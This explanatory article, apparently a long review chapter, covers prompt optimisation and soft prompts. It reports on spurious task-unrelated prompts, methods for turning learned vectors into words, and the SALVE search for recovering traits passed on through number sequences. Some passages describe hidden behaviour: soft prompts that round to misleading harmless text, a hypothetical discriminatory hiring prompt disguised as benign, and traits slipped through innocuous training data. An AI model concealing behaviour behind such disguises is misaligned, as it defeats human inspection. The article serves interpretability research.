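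Every model learned practically as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones, whatever the number of examples. Results for misleading templates varied by model. One version of T0, a model trained on hundreds of written prompts, did as well with moderately misleading templates as with instructive ones but worse with extremely misleading ones. ALBERT, a much smaller model, did better with extremely misleading templates than with moderately misleading ones. Each model did significantly better with instructive templates than with at least one of the two misleading kinds, so the wording had some effect. Removing the template text altogether usually hurt performance much more than replacing it with irrelevant text.

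The labelled examples weaken this test of whether the models understood the instructions, because they show the task by themselves. iPrompt leaves demonstrations out when it scores a prompt for the same reason. Webson and Pavlick also tested without examples, but most models then did little better than chance. Of those that could do the task, the smallest T0 model did about as well with misleading templates as with instructive ones. T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, was the only one to show significant differences between all the template categories, though Webson and Pavlick thought it still did too well with the bad templates.

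These models are old, and the T0++ results already suggested that a prompt's meaning matters more when a model has had more training on instructions. But research from 2026 shows that newer models can still do well with prompts that have no apparent connection to the task.

### A burning scroll for word problems

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for fluent prompts that appear unrelated to the task. The language model Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24 candidates in the form of odd personas, rituals and protocols. A filter rejected any that contained forbidden words, which for mathematics included "number", "equation" and "calculate". They also instructed the model to avoid general advice about being correct or precise.

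The target model ran each surviving candidate on training questions. Three times, the proposer rewrote the best five into 24 new prompts. Each round used mostly new questions, plus some from earlier rounds so that the prompts would keep working on those. The researchers chose the final prompt using validation data and tested it on questions the search had not used.

They did this for seven benchmarks covering mathematics, medicine, science, general knowledge and murder mysteries. The baselines were seven general-purpose prompts, including zero-shot chain of thought, a prompt for step-by-step reasoning that contains no examples. They also ran PromptWizard, an optimiser that is given a description of the task. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

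| Target model | Zero-shot chain of thought | PromptWizard | Unrelated prompts, one per benchmark | One unrelated prompt for all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 | 34.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.8 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

On the largest model, the unrelated prompts beat PromptWizard, the task-aware optimiser, by about five points and chain of thought by more than 13, but on the smallest model they did not beat chain of thought. PromptWizard's prompts were nearly three times as long on average, so greater length does not explain the unrelated prompts' advantage over it.

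The winning prompt for Qwen3.5-27B on school mathematics would not lead a reader to guess that the questions are about arithmetic. It casts the model as an archivist who burns each question "until only one symbol survives the flames". It tells the model not to describe the smoke or the paper, to use few words, and to end with a line that begins "Final answer:".

### What the strange prompts have in common

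The prompts are more relevant to their tasks than they look. For the science questions, the best prompt for Qwen3.5-27B describes four tiles, only one of which fits an empty slot. The model should place that tile, explain nothing and end with its letter. Without the metaphor, this is an instruction to choose one of four options and answer briefly in a fixed format. Batorski and colleagues break down a similar prompt and note that its four catalogue cards stand for the four answers. They found that the embeddings of their prompts were no closer to those of task descriptions than the embeddings of random text were. But embedding similarity mostly reflects subject matter, so it could easily miss a format instruction written as a metaphor.

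The single prompt that worked for all seven benchmarks on Qwen3.5-27B has hardly any metaphor. It tells the model to remove conversation, context and justification, and to give only the result. Its average score matched that of the seven separate prompts.

Short answers may have had an advantage in this study. The paper's appendix lists a limit of 256 tokens per response. If that limit applied throughout, a model that reasoned at length could have reached it before giving an answer. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, Qwen3.5-27B scored 92% with the burning scroll but between 47% and 83% with the seven general-purpose prompts, which is low for a model of its size in 2026. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, report an average starting accuracy of 97% on GSM8K and a similar dataset with five other models. The two studies used different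 prompts and models, and Batorski and colleagues did not test this explanation, so it remains a guess. If it is right, the unrelated prompts worked partly by stopping the model from writing too much.

Another experiment replaced most of the text with invented strings such as "b9#yk-w3", leaving only a little English, including "Pick the mark", "No extra text" and the rule for the last line. On the science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with such a prompt, about the same as with the tiles (54.4%) and well above the best general-purpose prompt (41.1%). This suggests the imagery was not needed, at least for this model and benchmark.

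However, the other parts of the prompt also matter. For murder mysteries on the smallest model, the researchers built up a prompt from its parts. The format rule alone gave accuracy near chance, but accuracy rose substantially after they added the requirement to choose one card, the tone of voice and the role of a librarian. Removing any part from the complete prompt lowered accuracy.

The prompts also transferred poorly to other models and tasks. A prompt found for OLMo-3-7B on GSM8K scored 89.7% with that model but 37.8% with Qwen3.5-0.8B, whose own prompt scored 53.2%. OLMo's prompt for medical questions scored 14.2% on GSM8K. The medical questions were multiple-choice, so the prompt presumably asked for a letter, which would be useless on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers.

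Batorski and colleagues then used the same search to find prompts for behaviour that the questions do not call for, such as always choosing option A. On the science questions, Qwen3.5-27B chose A 92.2% of the time when told directly to pick the first answer, and 99.7% of the time with a prompt about a cave in which only the first breath makes a visible cloud. With invented strings, it chose A only 56.7% of the time. Nothing in a science question suggests choosing A regardless of what the options say, so the prompt had to supply that idea. The cave story does, and a careful reader could work out from it that the model will choose A.

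A metaphor can also be too vague. One prompt meant to make the model's answers to word problems prime numbers specified an ending that "cannot be arranged in rows or split into smaller pieces". Qwen3.5-27B gave a prime answer 15.4% of the time with the search's prompts and 65.7% when told to pick a prime number. For answers below ten, the figures were 18.3% and 78.0%. The smaller models did not benefit from the plain instruction in the same way, perhaps because they were worse at following it.

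### Sentences that are true and do not help

Prompts can score well without describing the task, and a sensible sentence in a prompt can be associated with a lower score. Gong and Wen looked for such sentences in the logs of three prompt optimisers, including GEPA. They compared each prompt with the next version and recorded the change in accuracy. Their main analysis used 2,095 of these pairs from the DSPy framework, covering 11 benchmarks.

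A simple comparison of edits would be misleading. An optimiser may add a warning because the prompt has been failing, in which case the warning would take the blame for a prompt that was already bad. Gong and Wen therefore estimated how likely each kind of edit was, given the previous prompt's length and room for improvement, the model, the dataset and similar facts. They gave more weight to edits that were unlikely in their circumstances, and then computed

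difference = weighted average gain with the edit − weighted average gain without it

Four differences remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

| What the edit added | Type of task | Difference in accuracy gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redundant or irrelevant information | Sequential, such as joining the last letters of words | −6.0 points |
| Encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning | Sequential | +6.2 points |
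| Directives such as "make sure to" or "do not" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Requests to be brief or simple | Logic, such as tracking coin flips | −8.3 points |

One of the directives, "Make sure to articulate the reasoning process clearly", was associated with lower scores. It is still reasonable advice for arithmetic, and the lower scores do not make it a false description of the task. Gong and Wen suggest that requests for brevity may suppress the step-by-step reasoning that logic puzzles need. But brevity may have helped in the experiments by Batorski and colleagues, so the same directive could help or hurt depending on the task and on how much the model is allowed to write.

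These results are associations, and Gong and Wen say they do not establish causes. The optimisers often changed several things at once. The effect in mathematics came mostly from one dataset, MultiArith, where the unadjusted difference was −27.7 points; on GSM8K, it was −1.9 points, from only 14 edits. The first two rows rely on GPT-4o's scores of the prompts for qualities such as irrelevant information. Only 7 of 19 expected correlations between such scores and simple measurements of the text held up.

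Other optimisers also commonly make several edits at once, as GEPA does in its revisions. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), the optimiser changed an average of 4.3 of a prompt's five parts in its first round and 1.3 in later rounds.

### When a score is evidence

How much a high score supports the claim that a prompt describes the task depends on how often other prompts would have scored as high. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

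odds after the test = odds before × P(high score | describes the task) / P(high score | does not)

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a text describes the task. If 90% of correct descriptions and 80% of other texts would score as high as this one, its score raises that chance only to 22%. If instead only 5% of other texts would score that high, the chance rises to 82%.

A search raises the second probability. Batorski and colleagues' procedure generates up to 96 candidates, 24 at the start and 24 in each of three rounds. If every unrelated text had an independent 1% chance of working well, there would be a 62% chance that at least one of 96 did. Testing on held-out questions filters out texts that did well on the search data only by luck, but not texts that really help for some reason other than their meaning, such as by making the answers short.

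The best unrelated text that a similar search can find is therefore a better baseline than an empty prompt. On Qwen3.5-27B, PromptWizard scored eight points higher than chain of thought, but unrelated prompts scored five points higher than PromptWizard, so its advantage over chain of thought is not evidence of understanding the tasks.

The benchmarks make this outcome likely because their questions already state the task. A word problem ends by asking how many apples are left, and a medical question lists the possible diagnoses. A capable model needs no prompt to know what to do, so the prompt mainly affects how it responds. But if the input is only "cat" or the numbers 2 and 5, the model could do many things with it. iPrompt's prompts helped GPT-3 a lot with arithmetic, but most of its prompts for the language tasks failed to identify the task, and there they did much worse than correct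 prompts. Scores on tasks like these are better evidence of whether a prompt has the right content.

They still don't guarantee a description. APE's capitalising instruction scored perfectly on rhymes, even though the input is a single word. AutoPrompt's continent prompt, "sequelsStationrough", also had to supply the task. The string must contain information about the task in a form OPT-1.3B can use, but a person given it with the name of an island would not know to answer with a continent.

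## Can a prompt learned as numbers be turned into words?

AutoPrompt's "sequelsStationrough" is at least made of word fragments. A soft prompt can carry far more information about a task, but it consists only of vectors, which an analyst can't read. If someone could turn those vectors into a sentence, it might describe what training had encoded in them.

### Training the vectors directly

Given a written prompt, the model looks up each token's vector, or embedding, in a table. Prompt tuning, Lester and colleagues' method, starts with a few vectors, often the embeddings of ordinary words, and repeats three steps.

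1. Put the vectors P before the embedded input and compute the loss on the correct output.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every number in P. The model's weights θ stay frozen.
3. Move each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, with η setting the step size:

P ← P − η × ∇_P L(θ, P)

AutoPrompt has to test its token swaps by running the model, but prompt tuning can keep its steps small enough for the gradient to be reliable. Every written prompt is also a soft prompt, since its embeddings are vectors. The best soft prompt of a given length therefore fits the training data at least as well as the best written prompt of that length.

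In practice, a soft prompt, which is learned as numbers, often fits a task better than a prompt written in words. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a model that accepts images to find objects in 20 specialised domains, such as aerial photographs, using ten annotated images for each. Soft prompts of one to three vectors scored 14.2 on a 100-point scale, compared with 12.5 for the best prompt search, 11.6 for GEPA, another search method, and 11.3 for handwritten instructions. Soft-prompt results varied by 20% to 28% between training runs, so the size of the lead is uncertain.

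A soft prompt can hold much of what reinforcement learning teaches a model. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of models from before and after such training and trained 256 vectors to make the earlier model in each pair reproduce the later one's correct answers. In 22 of 23 settings in mathematics, coding and agent tasks, the vectors recovered at least 90% of the improvement. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same benchmarks to pick the best version of each soft prompt. Still, a faithful translation of such a prompt into words would describe what reinforcement learning had changed.

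### Rounding to the nearest word

The obvious way to read a soft prompt is to round each vector to the token whose embedding is closest, usually the one with the highest dot product. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, with "sheep" at (1, 0) and "film" at (0, 1). The vector (2, 1.9) has a dot product of 2 with "sheep" and 1.9 with "film", so it rounds to "sheep". The vector (2, −3) also rounds to "sheep", but the model receives the full vectors and may respond to the two quite differently.

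With real soft prompts, rounding mostly returns the words that training started from. Zhang and colleagues found that, in soft prompts for six models, 84% to 100% of the vectors were still closest to their starting token. In five of the models, the vectors had nevertheless moved a long way. Their median cosine similarity to the starting token was 0.25 to 0.34 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). In the sixth, a version of GPT-OSS, the vectors had hardly changed direction, but the trained prompt had a large effect on the model, while the starting vectors had almost none.

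In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It*, rounding each trained vector to its nearest text token or image patch kept most of the improvement. But training had started from a blank space, and the nearest text tokens stayed close to it, so a reader could learn nothing from the resulting text.

### Any text will do

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, proposed that rounding can produce any text whatever, regardless of the task. Their waywardness hypothesis says that for every prompt length n, model and dataset, there is a small number Δ with the following property. For any text t of n tokens, some soft prompt P satisfies both

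|loss(P) − loss(P*)| < Δ

round(P) = t

P* is the best soft prompt of that length, and both losses are measured on test data. The result means that someone can choose an instruction for a different task, or a line of computer code, and some soft prompt will round to exactly that text and still do the original task almost as well as P*.

To find such prompts, Khashabi and colleagues added a penalty to the usual loss for moving away from the chosen text's embeddings E(t):

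loss(P) + γ × ‖P − E(t)‖² / n

A larger γ keeps the vectors closer to the text but lowers accuracy somewhat; they mostly used 0.01. They ran this on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) for five classification tasks. The chosen texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences. For each text, they also trained a soft prompt of the same length without the penalty. The last column of the table shows how closely the rounded words matched the chosen text, where 100 is a perfect match.

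| Task | Accuracy without the penalty | Accuracy with it | Match with the chosen text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, two labels | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five labels | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One soft prompt sorted news stories by topic with 89.2% accuracy, but when rounded to words it exactly matched an instruction for a different task, writing down what follows from two given facts. Accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average, whether the text chosen for the prompt to round to was a true description of the task or irrelevant.

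Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons: infinitely many vectors round to each token, as in the sheep example, and a deep network can turn small differences in its input into large differences in its output. The effect was stronger in bigger models. On two-label film reviews, the smallest GPT-2 lost 1.2% in accuracy and the largest lost 0.2%. The effect was weaker for very short prompts of four vectors, which could not both do the task and match the text well.

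The researchers deliberately steered these prompts towards misleading text, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces it. Some of the words that failed to match were informative. In one film-review prompt, "passive sheep" came out as "terrible sheep", and "terrible" is one of the five labels. But an analyst who sees only the rounded text can't tell which words to trust. Khashabi and colleagues point out that a company could sell a soft prompt for ranking job applicants that rounds to a harmless description but discriminates against a minority.

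One way around the problem is to round during training instead of afterwards. Nando Tezoh and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Wen and colleagues that repeatedly projects the vectors onto real tokens and computes the gradient at those tokens. This optimises the effect of the actual words, but the resulting prompts still aren't fluent.

### Letting the model describe its own soft prompt

Rounding treats each vector separately and ignores what the model does with it. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) presents InSPEcT, a four-step method that uses the model's own processing of the vectors.

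1. Run the model on the soft prompt and record the internal representation of each vector at one layer, called the source layer.
2. Write a second prompt that lists descriptions of other tasks, such as "Identify the type of this email: spam or not spam". End it with a row of placeholders, one for each vector.
3. Run the model on the second prompt, but at a chosen target layer, replace the placeholders' representations with the recorded ones.
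4. Let the model continue the text. Since the prompt is a list of task descriptions, the model should add another one.

Ramati and colleagues tested this on two Llama models, using soft prompts for four of the five tasks in the table above. They left out the question task because its soft prompts performed poorly. The descriptions often matched the right task. One description for the news data was "Identify the topic of this article: technology, business, sports, world", which includes all four labels. Descriptions generally improved as a soft prompt became more accurate during training.

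The descriptions sometimes reflected the soft prompt's weaknesses as well as the task. For film reviews with five labels, they often mentioned only "good", "bad" and "neutral". The soft prompts behind these incomplete descriptions also had trouble with the missing labels, and the model called 50.1% of the "terrible" reviews "bad". But it labelled 55.4% of the "great" reviews correctly, so a reader who took the three-label description literally would have mispredicted the model's label for most of those reviews.

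Another test used a dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in it are spuriously associated with particular answers, and a model can use them as shortcuts. Ramati and colleagues changed the second prompt to ask which features the task relied on. As training progressed, shortcut words became more frequent in the output, while common and random words became slightly less frequent. When a shortcut word appeared, the model's predictions also tended to favour the associated answer. This is some evidence that InSPEcT can reveal how a soft prompt does its task, but a soft prompt might also make the model write in the style of the training sentences, which would produce the same words even if the output weren't describing a shortcut. Ramati and colleagues did not test whether editing a description and turning it back into vectors would change the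 model's behaviour.

Choosing the layers is a serious practical problem. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found no recommended layers in the original paper or its code, so they tried all 1,024 combinations of source and target layer in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Most combinations produced nonsense. They had to choose the best one by comparing its output with the correct description, which an analyst with an unknown soft prompt does not have. With so many combinations, a few may also produce the right labels by luck. When they chose the layers using one group of synthetic tasks and tested them on others, InSPEcT recovered none of the labels.

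### Training a translator

Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a model to translate soft prompts. To get enough training examples, they had a language model invent 5,500 classification datasets, each with five related labels and 100 sentences per label. They trained a soft prompt of 20 vectors for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each dataset. Then they fine-tuned a copy of that model to read the vectors and write the five labels.

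On datasets held out from this training, the translator recovered 80% of the labels on average. Its outputs often included extra words from the same subject. The table shows three examples.

| True labels | Translator's output | Accuracy of the soft prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pity, empathy, compassion, mercy, sorrow | compassion, sorrow, mercy, pity, empathy | 41% |
| abundant, profitable, bountiful, prosperous, plentiful | abundant, plentiful, fruitful, bountiful, prosperous, rich, successful, booming | 75% |
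| gps, lidar, braille, sonar, radar | model, google, braille, echolocation, sonar | 93% |

The first row looks like a perfect translation, but the model got most of the answers wrong with that soft prompt. Kongsomjit and colleagues suggest that the vectors may contain the right instruction but the model may fail to carry it out. Even if that is right, the list of labels describes the dataset much better than it describes the model's behaviour.

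They trained another translator on 539 more varied tasks, including summarising and writing questions, and tested it on 96 others. Here they used the translations as prompts, sampling ten for each task and keeping the one that worked best on training data. They then measured how closely the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones. The translations scored 0.22 on average and the soft prompts about 0.7, so the translations kept roughly 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's descriptions.

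The 32% ratio doesn't measure how much of the soft prompt's content was translated, because it doesn't subtract the score of a generic prompt with no information about the task, and 16% of the translations did worse than that prompt. But the original task descriptions scored only about 0.24 on the training tasks, so even a perfect description of the task would have fallen far short of the soft prompts, which were trained on hundreds of worked examples. The translations also worked on GPT-4o mini, a different company's model, which suggests that they contain ordinary task information and not just phrases that suit Llama.

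The main weakness is in the training labels. Nobody knows what a soft prompt really contains, so Kongsomjit and colleagues labelled each one with a description of its task. Suppose the city council in the earlier example had trained a soft prompt on its archive, and the vectors made the model rely only on exclamation marks. The label would still be "Mark the letter urgent if someone is in danger or a service has failed", and training would penalise the translator for mentioning exclamation marks. Kongsomjit and colleagues acknowledge that their translator learns what the task is but not how the soft prompt does it. They propose building tasks out of known subtasks, so that the labels could include some of the steps.

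The translator's wrong descriptions are as fluent as its correct ones. It described a soft prompt for classifying film reviews into five labels as one that sorts messages into invitations, requests to share a tweet, and other information. For a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, it named both labels correctly but wrongly added that the texts were Amazon food reviews.

### Asking what a new word means

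A soft prompt can be a single vector used as a word inside a normal sentence. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, and trained only that word's embedding. The training prompts were ordinary questions followed by "Give me a … answer", with the new word filling the gap. The preferred responses all had one property, such as being a single sentence or flattering the user, but the training data never described that property.

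Hewitt and colleagues then asked the model what the word meant, sometimes by asking for synonyms. They also asked it 12 questions, such as what kinds of responses the word describes, and had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarise the answers as an instruction. For a word trained on incorrect answers, Gemma wrote that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

To check these answers, they replaced the new word with its description and ran the model again, a test they call plug-in evaluation. The score is the share of the gap between normal responses and the training examples that the description closes:

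share closed = (result with the description − normal result) / (training examples − normal result)

Gemma's normal responses averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. A description that brought the average down to 2 would close 98% of the gap (40.9 of 41.7 sentences).

| Property of the training responses | New word | Questionnaire summary | Best single synonym |
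| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The summaries worked nearly as well as the learned words on average (83% and 92%), but a high score doesn't make a summary accurate. The summary for wrong answers included instructions to give a random word or a string of characters. It closed 127% of the gap, which means it made the answers worse than those in the training examples.

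Single words were less effective. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the single-sentence word. A person would not read "lack" as a request for brevity, but asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

Many of the other synonyms seem to come from the embedding the new word started with, as with rounding. The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The word for frequent use of "like" started with "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Some synonyms did reflect the training, such as "lengthy" for long answers and "unproductive" for refusals.

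The questionnaire has a different problem because Gemma answers it with the new word in the prompt, so the answers may show the behaviour as well as describe it. If they are all very short, Gemini can work out from their length that the word means "short", which would be a form of instruction induction. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with "like". For comparison, they gave Gemini the answers to nearly identical questions without the new word, but this makes a difference in style easier to notice, so Gemini could still have used style to work out the meaning.

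A control in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* shows how much the procedure for putting a soft prompt into words can contribute to the result. When the researchers asked the model directly about its soft prompt, it usually described the blank space from which training had started. With the soft prompt active, they then had the model describe the objects in each training image, and summarised the descriptions as an instruction. This instruction scored 12.5, as high as the best prompt search, but the same procedure without the soft prompt scored 12.2. The soft prompt improved the instruction in 10 of the 20 domains and made it worse in the other 10.

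The same researchers trained soft prompts on simple arithmetic. The model couldn't explain these prompts on their own, but it often gave an exact description when the question kept the context from training. Hewitt and colleagues likewise repeated the training phrase "Give me a … answer" when they asked about a new word. SALVE, a method for finding traits hidden in training data, adds a search to verbalisation.

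### When the right words have no effect

Plug-in evaluation assumes that a good description will work as a prompt. Zhang and colleagues found a possible exception in a soft prompt that gave a GPT-OSS model the mathematical skills of a version trained with reinforcement learning. With the soft prompt, the model was more likely to write "But", "Check" and question marks, and less likely to write "So" and "Thus". The soft prompt led the model to check its intermediate results instead of moving straight on.

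They then wrote this as an instruction to question and check each intermediate result before continuing. To compare the instruction with the soft prompt, they measured how far the model's next-token probabilities were from those of the trained version. Their measure, KL divergence, is 0 when the two are identical. The soft prompt reduced the divergence from 0.225 to 0.030, closing 86.8% of the gap. The instruction closed 2.1%, and a longer one closed 1.6%.

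Zhang and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt "does not learn a message that can be put into words". That goes further than the evidence, which comes from one soft prompt and a few handwritten instructions, with no search for better ones. The measure is also demanding, because it counts every difference in phrasing as well as the habit of checking. "It checks its intermediate results" may be a good, if incomplete, description even though it fails as a prompt. A reader given this description would expect more second thoughts in the model's working, which is what Zhang and colleagues observed. Plug-in evaluation would still score it very low, although it scored "lack" fairly high.

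## Can prompt search find a trait hidden in training data?

Putting a soft prompt into words is most useful when a human reader can't make sense of the training data. In subliminal learning, for example, a student model can acquire a preference for cats by training on number sequences from a teacher model that has that preference. Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and found that language models could not infer the animal by inspecting the numbers. Hu and colleagues tried to recover it with a prompt search.

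### How numbers can carry a preference

A typical query gives the teacher three numbers, such as 796, 689 and 494, and asks for up to ten more. One reply begins 873, 762, 654, 546. Nothing in the reply suggests a cat, but the system prompt's words about cats slightly shift each digit's probability, because the teacher computes it from its whole input. Training pushes the student to match the shifted probabilities across 10,000 replies, and the resulting weight changes can also affect how it answers questions about animals. Hu and colleagues treat this as a special case of context distillation.

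*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier findings about the mechanism. First, most of the signal is at the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different tokens, and masking those positions during training mostly removes the effect. Second, some words and numbers are linked inside a model, so raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087".

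The effect is fragile. Students usually train with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank limits how complicated it can be. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that a preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and that the effect disappeared when all the weights could change. The effect also depends on the prompt. One student trained with its default system prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt but only 12.9% with no system prompt. Before training, the figure was 8.9%. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that across 30 traits, the strength of transfer varied a lot, though related traits formed consistent clusters.

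It is also unclear whether the student acquires a love of cats or only a tendency to mention them. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on numbers from teachers told to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The description "hates cats" is therefore true of the teacher but would mislead anyone using it to predict the student's answers. However, the result depends on the trait, since students of teachers that hated owls or the colour crimson rarely named them as favourites.

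### Why the teacher's own prompt fits best

Hu and colleagues look for the system prompt s that gives the original model, with weights θ₀, the lowest loss on the numbers. They first show that, under ideal conditions, this search would recover the teacher's prompt, s*.

Suppose the teacher is the same model with s* in its input, and it answers queries x with responses y drawn from its full probability distribution. The expected loss of a candidate prompt s is

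L(θ₀, s) = E [ −log p(y | x, s) ]

Adding and subtracting log p(y | x, s*) splits this into two parts:

L(θ₀, s) = E [ −log p(y | x, s*) ] + E [ log ( p(y | x, s*) / p(y | x, s) ) ]

The first part is the average entropy of the teacher's responses, which measures how unpredictable they are. The second is the average KL divergence between the teacher's distribution and the one the candidate prompt produces:

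L(θ₀, s) = average entropy under s* + average KL( p(· | x, s*) ‖ p(· | x, s) )

The entropy does not depend on s. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero when s = s*, so no other prompt can have a lower expected loss than the teacher's.

For example, suppose the cat prompt makes the teacher write a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4. The cat prompt itself has an expected loss of 0.673. A prompt that makes the two digits equally likely has a loss of 0.693, and one that gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.778. The last prompt favours the right digit, but so strongly that it does worse than the prompt with no preference.

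For s* to be the only minimum, no two prompts can produce exactly the same output probabilities. Hu and colleagues extend a 2026 proof by Nikolaou and colleagues to show that such a match has probability zero. The proof assumes smooth activation functions, initial weights drawn from a continuous random distribution, and a finite number of gradient steps in training. It also treats weights as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

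The proof shows that the best prompt is unique, but not how much worse the second-best prompt must be, so a text about something else could have nearly the same loss. The proof also counts "You adore cats" and "You love cats" as different prompts, and it doesn't imply that texts with similar meanings have similar losses. Only experiments can show whether a search that gets close to the minimum loss finds a text about cats.

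Real datasets also depart from the ideal conditions, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the teacher's prompt has the lowest loss on them. They contain 10,000 examples rather than infinitely many. The default settings for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the main model in the study, sample only from the most likely tokens and make repeated tokens less likely. A filter then removes badly formatted replies.

### Asking for the prompt and checking the answer

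Hu and colleagues' method, Search-Aided Latent Verbalization (SALVE), gets its candidate texts from a soft prompt and tests them as ordinary words.

1. Put 128 vectors where the system prompt would go, and train them to lower the loss on the numbers. This is prompt tuning.
2. With the soft prompt in place, ask the model to repeat its system prompt and nothing else. The program alternates between four wordings of this request and supplies the start of the reply, such as an opening quotation mark.
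3. Keep four partial texts, all empty at first, and have the model write 16 possible next sentences for each.
4. Remove the soft prompt. Use each of the 64 resulting texts as the system prompt and compute the loss on 256 training examples.
5. Keep the four texts with the lowest loss and repeat steps 3 and 4, for 12 rounds in all. Return the text that had the lowest loss at any point.

Step 4 is necessary because the model often ignores the soft prompt and either gives a generic answer, such as "You are a helpful assistant", or repeats the user's request. Building the text one sentence at a time works because the loss of the opening sentences generally predicts the loss of the whole text.

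The vectors in step 1 start as random noise, so if SALVE's text mentions cats, the word can't be left over from a starting embedding. Some of the synonyms in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment did seem to be left over in this way.

### A similar loss without the animal

Hu and colleagues ran SALVE and several other optimisers five times each on data for cats, dogs, eagles and owls. LARGO, SALVE's precursor, also has the model describe a soft prompt in words, but it takes a single answer and uses it to start the next round of training. GBDA and PGD use gradients to adjust blends of tokens, then convert the blends into real tokens. A prompt "names the animal" if it contains the animal's name or a synonym such as "feline".

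An empty prompt has an average loss of 0.523 and the teacher's prompt has 0.410, so the possible drop is 0.113. SALVE's loss is 0.437, which gives it

(0.523 − 0.437) / 0.113 = 76% of the possible drop

The table gives the same calculation for the other methods. The last column shows how often the original model named the right animal as its favourite when the recovered text was its system prompt.

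| Prompt | Average loss | Share of possible drop | Names the animal | Favourite animal matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher's prompt | 0.410 | 100% | yes | 98% |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 76% | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| SALVE, sampling whole texts | 0.441 | 73% | 18 of 20 | 86% |
| LARGO | 0.449 | 65% | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| GBDA | 0.452 | 63% | 0 of 20 | 9% |
| PGD | 0.461 | 55% | 0 of 20 | 7% |
| GCG | 0.470 | 47% | 0 of 20 | 7% |
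| Empty | 0.523 | 0% | no | 4% |
| OPRO | 0.551 | −25% | 0 of 20 | 9% |

Three other optimisers that took fluency into account also never produced text that named the animal. But SALVE's best text for the cat data begins "You are a highly enthusiastic and knowledgeable assistant with a profound love for cats".

GBDA achieved 63% of the possible drop in loss but never named the trait. Its best string for the cat data contains "Animals", "likes" and "loving", but also "Bermuda" and "chocolates". A reader might guess that the trait involves affection for animals, but would have no reason to think of cats. Much of the drop may come from the enthusiastic tone of the teacher's prompt rather than the animal, though Hu and colleagues did not test this. GBDA's strings were limited to the length of the teacher's prompt, about 30 tokens, while SALVE could use up to 256. That gave SALVE an advantage,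 but 30 tokens are enough to name a cat, since the teacher's prompt does so.

LARGO's loss was almost the same as GBDA's, yet seven of its prompts named the animal. None of its prompts for the owl data mentioned owls. The best one described a passion for "Bumblebee like birds", which fits the numbers fairly well but describes the wrong animal.

SALVE's sentence-by-sentence search was not essential here. A version that sampled many complete texts and kept the best also named the animal in 18 of 20 runs. SALVE probably did better than LARGO mainly because it had many wordings to choose from, although the two methods also train their soft prompts differently.

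OPRO failed because its proposer has to find the rule by reading the examples. Hu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher told to use only the digits 6 and 7, a pattern that is easy to see in its replies. OPRO then recovered the instruction in all five runs, as did SALVE and LARGO.

### Finding a trait the student did not learn

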